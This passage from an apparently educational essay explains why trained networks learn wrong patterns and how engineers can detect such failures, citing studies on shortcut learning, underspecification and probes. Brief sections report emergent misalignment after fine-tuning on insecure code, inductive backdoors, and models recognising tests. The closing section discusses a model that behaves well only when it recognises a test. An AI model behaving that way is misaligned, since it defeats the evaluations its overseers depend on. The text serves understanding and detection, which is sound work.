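of the volume of all solutions that fit. If *g* is one in a thousand and ε is 0.2, then 116 examples bring this below 1%. The number of parameters matters only through *g*.

The formula compares averages over many training sets. It also limits the average share of bad solutions only if the share doesn't tend to be smaller for training sets that leave more solutions. The researchers have no proof that this holds in general, but it held in their experiments.

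Those experiments used random parameters, redrawn until a network fitted its training data perfectly. For two overlapping clouds of points, at least 75% of the networks that fitted 30 examples had test errors below 20%, and only one in 1,000 had an error above 40%. A network with ten times as many parameters gave almost the same results. In another experiment, a network with 140 million parameters learned to distinguish motorcycles from aeroplanes. With ten images of each, the solutions found by random search averaged 75% accuracy. Larger training sets made the search too slow, so these results cover only small problems. Gradient descent also doesn't sample solutions evenly, but it would need an enormous bias towards bad solutions to find them regularly.

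### Failures that need help

A two-label network can represent any degree of failure, because every accurate network has an opposite with the same architecture. Ordinary training can produce that opposite if someone reverses all the labels. If the network must also classify a small, correctly labelled training set correctly, it can learn those cases as exceptions. But whoever reverses the labels must first know the correct ones, so making a network reliably wrong in this way takes as much information as making it reliably right, as expected from the reversal argument. The random labels that Liu and colleagues used contained no such information, and they made the network less accurate but not worse than chance.

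A learner can also do worse than chance by accident, as in Kowalczyk's game, where the learner has a small sample and cases with opposite labels look alike. More data from the same source correct the problem. With larger samples, ordinary training would do worse than chance only if it found solutions that are extremely rare among those that fit the data. But these results all assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, and a network can fit its training data perfectly by relying on a pattern that holds only in that data.

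## Trained networks that learn the wrong pattern

In *shortcut learning*, a network relies on an easy feature that turns out to be unreliable, like the learner in section 1 that judged oatmeal by its colour. This happens in ordinary training, even without small samples or poisoned data, and the direction of the resulting errors is often predictable.

### A duck on a lawn

Suppose an engineer wants a model that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. In every training photograph, the waterbirds have water behind them and the landbirds have land. For simplicity, the model receives only two numbers. The bird's shape gives 0.5 for a waterbird and −0.5 for a landbird, and the background gives 1 for water and −1 for land. The background values are larger because the background fills more of the picture. The model multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and answers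 "waterbird" if the total is positive.

The weights start at zero, and gradient descent changes each one in proportion to its feature's value. Here every photograph changes the two weights in the same ratio, so the background ends up with twice the weight of the shape, say 1 and 0.5.

| Photograph | From the shape | From the background | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | right |
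| Landbird on land | −0.25 | −1 | −1.25 | right |
| Waterbird on land | 0.25 | −1 | −0.75 | wrong |
| Landbird on water | −0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | wrong |

The model classifies 100% of its training photographs correctly, but if the engineer then uses it at a farm where the ducks sleep on a lawn and the hens live beside a pond, its accuracy falls to 0%. The model has learned something about shape, but the background has more influence on its answers.

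It is hard to blame the learner for this. "Waterbirds have webbed feet" and "waterbirds have water behind them" fit the training photographs equally well, and a million more photographs of the same kind would not separate them. The data left the truth undetermined, as they do for green and grue. A single photograph of a duck on a lawn would be enough for this model. To get that one right as well as the others, it has to give the shape more than twice the weight of the background, and it is then right about all four kinds. (A large network might instead memorise the duck as an exception.)

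### Fifty features that all work

The network relied on the background in that example because its signal was stronger. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found with artificial data that a network can also rely on a feature because it is simpler (*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*). They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of cuts needed to separate the two labels. One feature needed a single cut, with one label at low values and the other at high values. The remaining 49 each needed four cuts, because the labels alternated across five bands of values. Each of the 50 features alone could predict the label perfectly.

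To see which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues *randomised* some of them, replacing each test case's value with one from another case picked at random. They then scored how well the network separated the two labels, with 1 for perfect and 0.5 for chance. The score fell to 0.5 when they randomised only the simple feature, but stayed at 1.0 when they randomised all the complex ones, even with 249 of them. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one, but they didn't learn them while it was present.

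The same thing happened with pictures that had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four popular kinds of network used only the digit, though one of them classified 95.4% of pictures correctly when it had to rely on the vehicles.

The training data could not have revealed a mistake in any of these networks, because every feature in it gave the correct answer. But changing the simple feature can reverse a network's answer, and the network remains just as confident when all the other features contradict the simple one.

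In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the complex features better predictors than the simple one. The simple feature carried no information about the label in 10% of cases, so predicting from it was right 95% of the time, while the complex features (now with seven bands) were still perfect. The networks got about 95% of new cases right, but only about 50% once the researchers randomised the simple feature. They scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training data, so they had presumably memorised most of the exceptions instead of switching to the complex features. Training several networks and combining their answers did not remove the preference for the simple feature in these experiments, and neither did *adversarial training*, which adds inputs altered to fool the network.

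This looks like a failure of the learner, because the data contained a pattern that fitted every example and the network could represent it. But the data were artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the result holds more widely.

### When a better pattern is worth its price

The amount of data may also matter. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare a learner to someone who has to send all the labels to a friend who already has the pictures. She can describe a pattern once and then send whatever corrections it needs. For *N* labels, the expected cost of using pattern *p* is

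*L*(*p*) + *N* · *ℓ*(*p*),

where *L*(*p*) is the length of the pattern's description in bits, and *ℓ*(*p*) is the pattern's average loss per label, measured in bits as in section 6. A complex true pattern becomes cheaper than a simple false cue when

*N* > (*L*(true) − *L*(false)) / (*ℓ*(false) − *ℓ*(true)).

The table applies this to the birds, with invented description lengths and accuracies.

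| Pattern | Description | Right in training | Cost per label | Cheapest for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 100 bits | 90% | 0.47 bits | up to about 5,150 photographs |
| Bird's shape | 2,100 bits | 99% | 0.08 bits | about 5,150 to 288,000 |
| Shape and camera marks | 22,100 bits | 99.9% | 0.01 bits | more than 288,000 |

The last pattern uses small marks that show which camera took a photograph, and so which birds are common in that place. This helps on photographs from the same cameras but can mislead the learner on photographs from new ones. More data therefore first moves the learner toward the true pattern and later away from it. In the farm example, the background always predicted the right label in training, so the denominator is zero and no amount of data makes the switch worthwhile.

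The length of a network's description is difficult to measure. Marty and colleagues estimate it by adding up the network's extra loss while it is still learning a pattern, so a pattern counts as simple if the network learns it from few examples. They tested the account on networks that classified handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. Each digit also had a colour, which was a simple but unreliable cue, and one of a set of watermarks, which were more informative but had to be memorised. The researchers measured the total extra loss for each feature on data where only that feature predicted the label. They used these totals to predict how many examples a network would need before it switched from one feature to another when both were available.

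The predicted and observed numbers had a correlation of 0.976. Noisier colours made networks abandon colour sooner, and a larger set of watermarks made them start using watermarks later. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden change.

The account measures simplicity by ease of learning, so it does not explain why colour is easier for networks to learn than shape. But it uses measurements of each feature alone to predict what happens when the features compete, and that prediction could have been wrong. Marty and colleagues accept that real features overlap more than the ones they used.

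Their formula also suggests another reading of Shah and colleagues' second experiment. The simple feature leaves 10% of the labels undetermined, and each of those takes one bit to encode, so a perfect feature would shorten the encoding by an average of only 0.1 bits per label. Suppose a network predicts labels from a complex feature at chance until it has seen 10,000 examples, and perfectly after that. Encoding the labels with the complex feature then takes about 10,000 bits in total, and the simple feature needs that many bits only once there are about 100,000 examples. So a training set can be large enough to teach a network the complex feature when no simpler one is available, but still ten times too small to make the network switch from the simple feature.

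Marty and colleagues argue that memorising or using a shortcut when data are scarce is "not a failure of the learner", because there is not yet enough data to justify the longer description that a better solution needs. This takes for granted how the learner describes each solution. A learner that could describe shape more briefly would have reached the truth from fewer photographs, so the original learner's inductive bias is still partly responsible.

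### Orbits without forces

A network can also predict accurately and still lack something that only a new task reveals. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the next positions of a sun and its planets from their earlier positions, given at regular intervals. On new solar systems, its R², a measure of fit with a maximum of 1, was above 0.9999.

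The researchers then *fine-tuned* the network, which means that they trained it further on a small amount of data for a new task. The task was to give the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, the strength of this force is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The network learned from the true forces at 1% of the positions in our own solar system, but its answers for the other positions were poor. A simple nearest-neighbour method did well with the same share of the forces when it received the masses, relative positions and velocities directly.

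In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that summarised the network's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which doesn't include distance.

Accurate predictions did not imply that the network had learned Newton's law, because orbits can be predicted without calculating forces. Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses before Newton explained them, and a network can likewise fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. They took networks that had learned to predict moves and fine-tuned them to output the whole board. The networks often got squares wrong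 but still produced a board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one, so they had kept the information they needed to predict the next move.

A lack of information about forces in the orbits could reasonably explain the five formulas, but not all of the results. A planet's acceleration is the force divided by its mass, or *Gm*₂/*r*², so its own mass cancels out and cannot be inferred from its orbit. In the test on our solar system, however, the researchers rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the mass. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more nearly equal masses, where each body's distance from their common centre gives the ratio of the masses, and the size and period of the orbit give the total. The results were much the same, and the formula was *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*ʳ.

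Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started training with no information about which bins were adjacent. Even after training, its internal codes for the bins matched the true positions only roughly (R² = 0.86), which makes distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead of bins, and added noise to the past positions during training so that the network would learn to handle its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions the network received. The table gives the R² for predicting each quantity from a weighted sum of the network's internal values.

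| Positions the network sees | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Newton's laws explain the first row. Over a short time Δ*t*, a planet's next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × (Δ*t*)².

A network that sees only two positions already has the first two terms, so it must work out the acceleration. A network that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse, as Kepler did. It also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. The network that resembles Kepler is therefore better at prediction, the task it was trained on.

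Liu and colleagues describe the limit of two positions as a minimal assumption, but choosing it requires knowing what kind of law to expect. The limit also suits their data, in which every sun had the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' simulations, the star's mass varied up to tenfold, so two positions would not have determined the acceleration.

For a single planet and a fixed sun, Newton's law implies Kepler's ellipses, so the orbits alone could not have favoured either account. The fine-tuning results are harder to explain this way, because the nearest-neighbour method shows that a learner with the right quantities could have used the same few forces. The first round of training had not given the network those quantities in a form it could use.

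### Old bird names and insecure code

Fine-tuning can also change a language model far more than its trainers expect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and other colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. It then answered some unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and described the telegraph as a recent invention.

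The bird names fit both a narrow pattern, "use old names for birds", and a broad one, "answer as people did in the nineteenth century". The examples do not show which one the trainers meant, and a model trained on many old books may learn the broad pattern just as easily. But the model had also learned from a huge amount of modern text, and a learner that gave this text more weight would have changed only how it named birds. The version where the request was for a security class shows that context can matter as much as the answers, because the harmless reason for the request made the broad, hostile pattern a worse explanation of the examples.

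### Pandas, gibbons and features nobody sees

In all these cases we know which pattern we wanted. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks whether we are always justified in calling the network's pattern the wrong one. An *adversarial example* is an input altered to make a network misclassify it. In a well-known case, researchers changed a picture of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Most researchers assumed that such networks had fitted random noise in their training data.

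Andrew Ilyas and colleagues cast doubt on this in 2019. They trained networks only on altered images, with labels that looked wrong to people, and the networks still classified ordinary new images well. When they trained networks on images without the features that people can't recognise, the networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images. So these features carry real information about the labels that holds beyond one training set.

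Buckner connects this with Goodman's riddle. He points out that Quine's appeal to evolution gives us some reason to trust the features we notice, but no reason to think the others are unreliable. A network might project equally reliable predicates that no human would think of. He speculates that this could be why AlphaFold, a deep-learning system, beat the best existing models on 40 of 43 proteins in its first competition to predict how proteins fold.

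Buckner also raises an objection to his own suggestion. A feature can be useful for prediction without being a real property of the object. We can use lens flare in a photograph to work out where the light came from, but the lens produced the flare. When Buckner regularly cycled through a forest where flickering sunlight gave him visual migraines, the migraines were a perfect sign that he was in that forest, but they were not a property of the forest. He calls such features *artifacts*, and thinks the features behind adversarial examples could be artifacts of how networks process images.

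A feature that people cannot see may still be real. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see striking patterns in plumage that looks plain to us. Buckner proposes checking whether very different learning methods find the same feature, and whether changing the feature changes anything else in the world, as treating his migraine would not have altered the forest. He acknowledges that the first check is limited because we need to know which design choices produce artifacts before we know what to vary.

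There is also evidence that the features are less alien than Buckner's argument requires. In an experiment he reports, Zhou and Firestone showed people nonsense images that networks had confidently labelled and asked them to guess the networks' labels. People did much better than chance on most of the images.

The network can be wrong about the panda even if the features it uses are real. In ordinary photographs, the fine detail that the network uses and the shape that people see nearly always go together, like the duck and the water behind it. The attacker changes the fine detail and leaves the shape alone. A learner cannot tell from the photographs which of the two the word "panda" refers to, because that depends on how people use the word, and people would still call the altered picture a panda.

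## How a systematic failure could be detected

People could tell the network was wrong about the altered panda because they already knew what the picture showed. An engineer with a new model usually knows the right answers only for cases she has labelled. Tests on those cases reveal some failures quickly, but others would stay hidden even after a billion tests.

### Eighty right out of two hundred

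The most direct check is a *held-out test*, in which the engineer keeps some labelled cases out of training and counts how many the model gets right. Suppose the two labels are equally frequent and the model gets 80 out of 200 right. If its answers were coin tosses, it would get 100 right on average, and the probability of 80 or fewer would be

*P* = Σ C(200, *k*) / 2²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003,

where *k* runs from 0 to 80 and C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* answers are right. That is good evidence that the model does worse than chance, if the assumptions behind the calculation hold.

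The test assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 200 photographs are ten near-identical shots of each of 20 birds. The model will probably give the same answer to all ten shots of a bird, so it has in effect answered 20 questions and got 8 right. Someone tossing a coin would get 8 or fewer right out of 20 about 25% of the time. The engineer also has to count every test she runs. If she tests 100 models that guess by coin toss, the chance that at least one gets 80 or fewer right is about one in four.

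The chance level also has to be right. If 120 of 200 bowls of oatmeal are tasty, a model that always answers "not tasty" gets 80 right without having learned anything. To check for this, the engineer can shuffle the labels among the bowls and score the same answers again. The fixed-answer model still scores 80. If a model scores far lower with the true labels than with shuffled ones, its answers must contain information about the labels.

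Finally, the low score must not come from the way she divides the data. Leaving out one case at a time can cause a low score, so it helps to try different divisions. Roadknight and colleagues tested a small neural network on artificial data, dividing the 256 cases into anything from 4 to 256 folds. The network got over 90% of new cases right with few folds, but well under 50% with many. They suggest that such a gap is a sign of too few cases, but the testing method may be a more likely cause, because the network did worse when it had more training data (255 cases with 256 folds, compared with 192 with 4 folds).

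Held-out tests need far more cases to detect a small failure than a large one. If a model is right 49% of the time, an engineer needs about 19,000 cases to get evidence as strong as 80 correct answers out of 200 would give.

### When more data makes a learner worse

A single score doesn't show whether a learner is improving. In Kowalczyk's game in section 9, the learners started far below chance but became reliable as the sample grew. The reversed version of Laplace's rule assigns a higher probability to the wrong symbol after every 1. An engineer can distinguish these two patterns by plotting a *learning curve*, which shows the error on new cases against the number of training examples.

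However, learning curves can rise for harmless reasons. Loog and Viering describe a learner that applies Laplace's rule to a fair coin. Before the first toss, it correctly gives heads a probability of 1/2, and its expected loss is 1 bit. The first toss moves its forecast to 2/3 or 1/3, which raises the expected loss to 1.08 bits. The expected loss reaches 1.10 bits after two tosses, then slowly falls back toward 1. The rule is reasonable, but it happened to start with the right answer, so the first few tosses tend to move it away.

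Ordinary methods can also have rising curves. In *peaking*, the error rises and then falls, typically when the number of examples is close to the number of features. A linear model then has just enough weights to fit every example exactly, so small errors in the data can change the weights a lot. In *dipping*, the error rises and never returns to its earlier low. Section 4 gave an example in which the hypothesis class lacked the truth and the learner minimised a substitute for the error. Loog and Viering also report artificial problems where the loss rises for a while even though the learner minimises the same loss used to judge it.

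Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, measured how often such rises happen with real data. They tested standard learners on 72 carefully chosen datasets, with 25 repetitions each. For each curve, they found the two sample sizes between which the error rose most and tested whether the rise was significant. They corrected for the number of possible pairs. (With 30 sample sizes there are 435 pairs, so a rise has to be significant at about 0.0001 instead of 0.05.)

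The error rose significantly on 11.1% of the learning curves. On 7.1%, the error at the largest sample size was significantly higher than at some smaller one, and 4.4% had a peak. The method allows up to 5% false alarms, so noise could in principle explain all the peaks, but not all the rises in error. Including curves on which the improvement did not slow down steadily brings the share to about 14%. That share ranged from 1.5% for decision trees to 58% for one kind of support vector machine, and was 60% for a dummy classifier that ignores the features and always predicts the most common label.

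A rising curve is therefore weak evidence of a perverse bias. An error that climbs from 10% to 15% is still far below chance, and it might fall again with more data. The evidence is stronger if the error passes the chance level and keeps rising. The engineer can also test whether the rise disappears when she changes the data preparation or the loss. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, rescaling the features rarely removed the rise, and they say that the causes remain unclear.

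### Three thousand tests without a mistake

Now suppose the model makes no mistakes on the test. As in section 4, a model with a true error rate of *e* gets *n* independent cases right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For an error rate of 0.1% and 3,000 cases, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05. A model with a higher error rate is even less likely to pass, so the engineer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the limit is about 3/*n*. To show with the same confidence that a model makes fewer than one mistake in a million cases, she would need about three million tests without a mistake.

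This limit applies only to the distribution that supplied the test cases. Suppose the model is always wrong about birds in snow, and one in 100,000 photographs shows snow. A test set of 3,000 photographs then has a 3% chance of including one with snow. If all the photographs come from a country where it never snows, the chance is zero. The model's error rate is below 0.1% in that country, but someone who wants to use the model in Norway can't rely on that figure.

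### Why green and grue pass the same tests

Goodman's riddle is the extreme case, because no number of observations before time *t* can distinguish its two hypotheses. Let *G* be the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and *H* the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue. Suppose that under both hypotheses, people examine the same stones at the same times, using a camera that reports the correct colour 98% of the time and whose errors are independent.

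1. Under *G*, a stone that somebody examines before *t* is green.
2. Under *H*, the same stone is grue. A grue stone that somebody examines before *t* is green, so it is green under *H* too.
3. The camera therefore reports "green" with probability 0.98 and "blue" with probability 0.02 under both hypotheses.
4. The probability of a whole record *D* is the product of the probabilities of its reports, so it is also the same under both, however long the record is.

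By Bayes' rule,

*P*(*G* | *D*) / *P*(*H* | *D*) = [*P*(*D* | *G*) / *P*(*D* | *H*)] × [*P*(*G*) / *P*(*H*)] = *P*(*G*) / *P*(*H*).

After a million stones, the odds between "green" and "grue" are the same as they were at the start. A better statistical test would not help, because its result can depend only on the record. If it wrongly answers "grue" 5% of the time when all emeralds are green, it also answers "grue" only 5% of the time when they are all grue.

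The proof works for any two patterns that agree on every case the tests can include, not only patterns involving colours or dates. It also works for any two models that give the same answers to those cases. To tell such models apart, an engineer has to test other cases or use evidence besides the answers.

### Testing new cases and changing one condition

If the engineer can collect cases from the untested region, she may need very few. A model that is always wrong about birds in snow will get the first such photograph wrong, and a model that is right half the time would get ten in a row wrong only about once in 1,024 tries. But she needs the correct labels for the new cases, and she has to know which region her tests missed. Adding photographs from ten more countries without snow would make her test set more varied but wouldn't reveal the problem.

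A tester who suspects that a particular condition causes the failure can change that condition and keep everything else the same. For example, she can cut a duck out of a photograph, paste it onto a picture of a lawn, and see whether the model's answer changes. She doesn't need to know what kind of bird it is, because a model that relies on the bird should give the same answer both times. Betley and colleagues made this kind of comparison in section 10, when they changed only the stated reason for requesting insecure code.

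This method can also test whether a learner has learned "green" or "grue". A technician can set a sorting machine's clock forward to 2040 and see whether it starts labelling the same stones blue. This shows what the machine will do in 2040, but nobody can check what colour emeralds will be in 2040 until then.

The method assumes that somebody has thought of the right condition and can change it alone. A pasted duck has unnaturally sharp edges, and the model may react to those instead of the lawn. A failure may also require a combination of conditions. With 30 yes-or-no conditions, the engineer can change each one separately in 30 tests, but there are more than a billion combinations. A model that fails only when five particular conditions change together would pass all 30 tests.

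### Models that agree until the data change

An engineer who doesn't know which condition to suspect can train several models on the same data and look for cases where they disagree. This works because the same training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently under new conditions, a problem D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) drew attention to in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Which model the engineer gets can depend on something as arbitrary as the random starting parameters.

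*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trains several models to perform similarly on ordinary data but differently elsewhere. The number of models that meet these requirements shows how far the data are from determining a single answer.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training data. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. A third rule, which accepts any string that starts with an opening bracket, fitted only part of the training data.

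| String | Kind of data | Counting | Nesting | First bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | training | accept | accept | accept |
| `(())))` | training | reject | reject | accept |
| `))(()` | training | reject | reject | reject |
| `())(()` | new | accept | reject | accept |
| `)(()` | new | accept | reject | reject |

Every model got at least 99% of the ordinary held-out strings right. Li and colleagues then tested the models on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of both brackets in an order that broke the nesting rule. Some models accepted nearly all of these strings and others rejected nearly all. A small group judged them by the first bracket. These models can't have been relying on this rule for ordinary strings, because it gets half of the unacceptable training strings wrong. The researchers suspect this rule was left over from early in training, and that the models had learned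 to suppress it only on the kind of strings they trained on.

Checking whether models disagree requires no labels, but disagreement shows only that the data did not determine the answer, not which model is right. Agreement can be more misleading, because all the models may share the same bias. In this experiment, all 60 one-layer models trained with a penalty on large parameters followed the counting rule. An engineer who wanted the nesting rule and trained only those models would have seen them all agree on the wrong rule. *Predicting is not Understanding* adds that a model can also do well under new conditions by accident, so one such result doesn't show that the model is reliable.

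### Which pattern does a model prefer?

We can also give a model ambiguous examples and see how it extends them. We could teach it that a hot bright bowl is tasty and a cold dull one is not, then ask about a hot dull one. A single answer could be an accident, so we would repeat this with many small sets of examples. Vafa and colleagues developed this idea into the *inductive bias probe*, which they also used on the orbit networks in section 10.

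One of their simpler tests concerns a piece that moves along a row of five positions. The model first learns to predict the next move (left, right or stay) from the earlier moves. The researchers want to know whether it also tends to group sequences by the piece's position, so they do the following:

1. They give each of the five positions a random label, 0 or 1.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 sequences, each labelled according to where the piece ends up.
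3. They record the copy's answers for other sequences.
4. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels.

If the model bases its answers on position, it should always give the same answer for two sequences that end in the same place, and often give different answers for two that end in different places. The second check matters because a model that always answered 0 would get a perfect score on the first.

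The scores run from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one. A transformer scored 0.48 on the first check and 0.68 on the second, while an LSTM, an older kind of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. But each model's top-rated move was always legal, so the ordinary task did not reveal the difference. In Othello, models that scored better on the probe also did better after fine-tuning on new tasks that depended on the board, which is some evidence that the probe measures something useful.

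The probe requires a tester to specify in advance which pattern to look for. A low score shows that the model does not favour that pattern, but it does not show what the model favours instead. For Othello, Vafa and colleagues had to propose a second pattern, based on which next moves are legal, and test for it separately. The probe also tests fine-tuned copies of the model, so it shows how the model learns something new, which may differ from how the original model produces its answers.

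### Looking inside the model

Two models that give the same answers may compute them differently, so their internal values can provide evidence that their answers do not. In section 10, Liu and colleagues told their two kinds of orbit network apart with *linear probes*, which test whether a weighted sum of internal values matches a chosen quantity.

But a probe could also recover the force fairly well from the network that fitted ellipses, so someone who had only that network might have concluded that it had learned Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues similarly point out that if several quantities can be predicted from the same internal values, a probe can't show which of them the model uses. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a probe works only if somebody knows what to look for.

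Li and colleagues examined their bracket models' *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that control how much each position in the input contributes to a result. They looked for heads that weighted positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones clearly differently from all other positions, on at least 80% of the ordinary strings containing both kinds of position. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings, so the researchers could predict a model's behaviour on those strings without testing it.

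Researchers often check this kind of explanation by disabling the part in question to see what changes. Here that check could have misled them, because some of the heads that predicted the nesting rule worked against it. Disabling a head also had an effect on ordinary strings that was only weakly related to its effect on new ones. The heads were therefore useful as a sign of the rule, even when they did not help carry it out. Li and colleagues could establish this only because they had many small models and could test which rule each one followed, and an engineer with a single large model has no such group for comparison.

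### Tests that a model can recognise

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can deliberately tamper with some classifiers in ways that no efficient test can detect. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that some language models show signs of recognising when they are being tested.

If a model can recognise tests, the word "examined" in Goodman's definition has a practical meaning. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test and badly otherwise is like Jackson's version of grue, in which things are green if examined and blue if not. In every test it recognises, it gives the same answers as a model that always behaves well, so by the earlier proof those tests can't distinguish the two.

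Jackson's condition is that an examined thing would have been the same if nobody had examined it. This is reasonable to assume about emeralds, but not about a model that can recognise tests. Still, the model can respond only to signs of a test in its input. An engineer can remove those signs from her tests, add them to ordinary requests, or study records of ordinary use to see whether the model behaves differently. She still has to work out which signs the model responds to.
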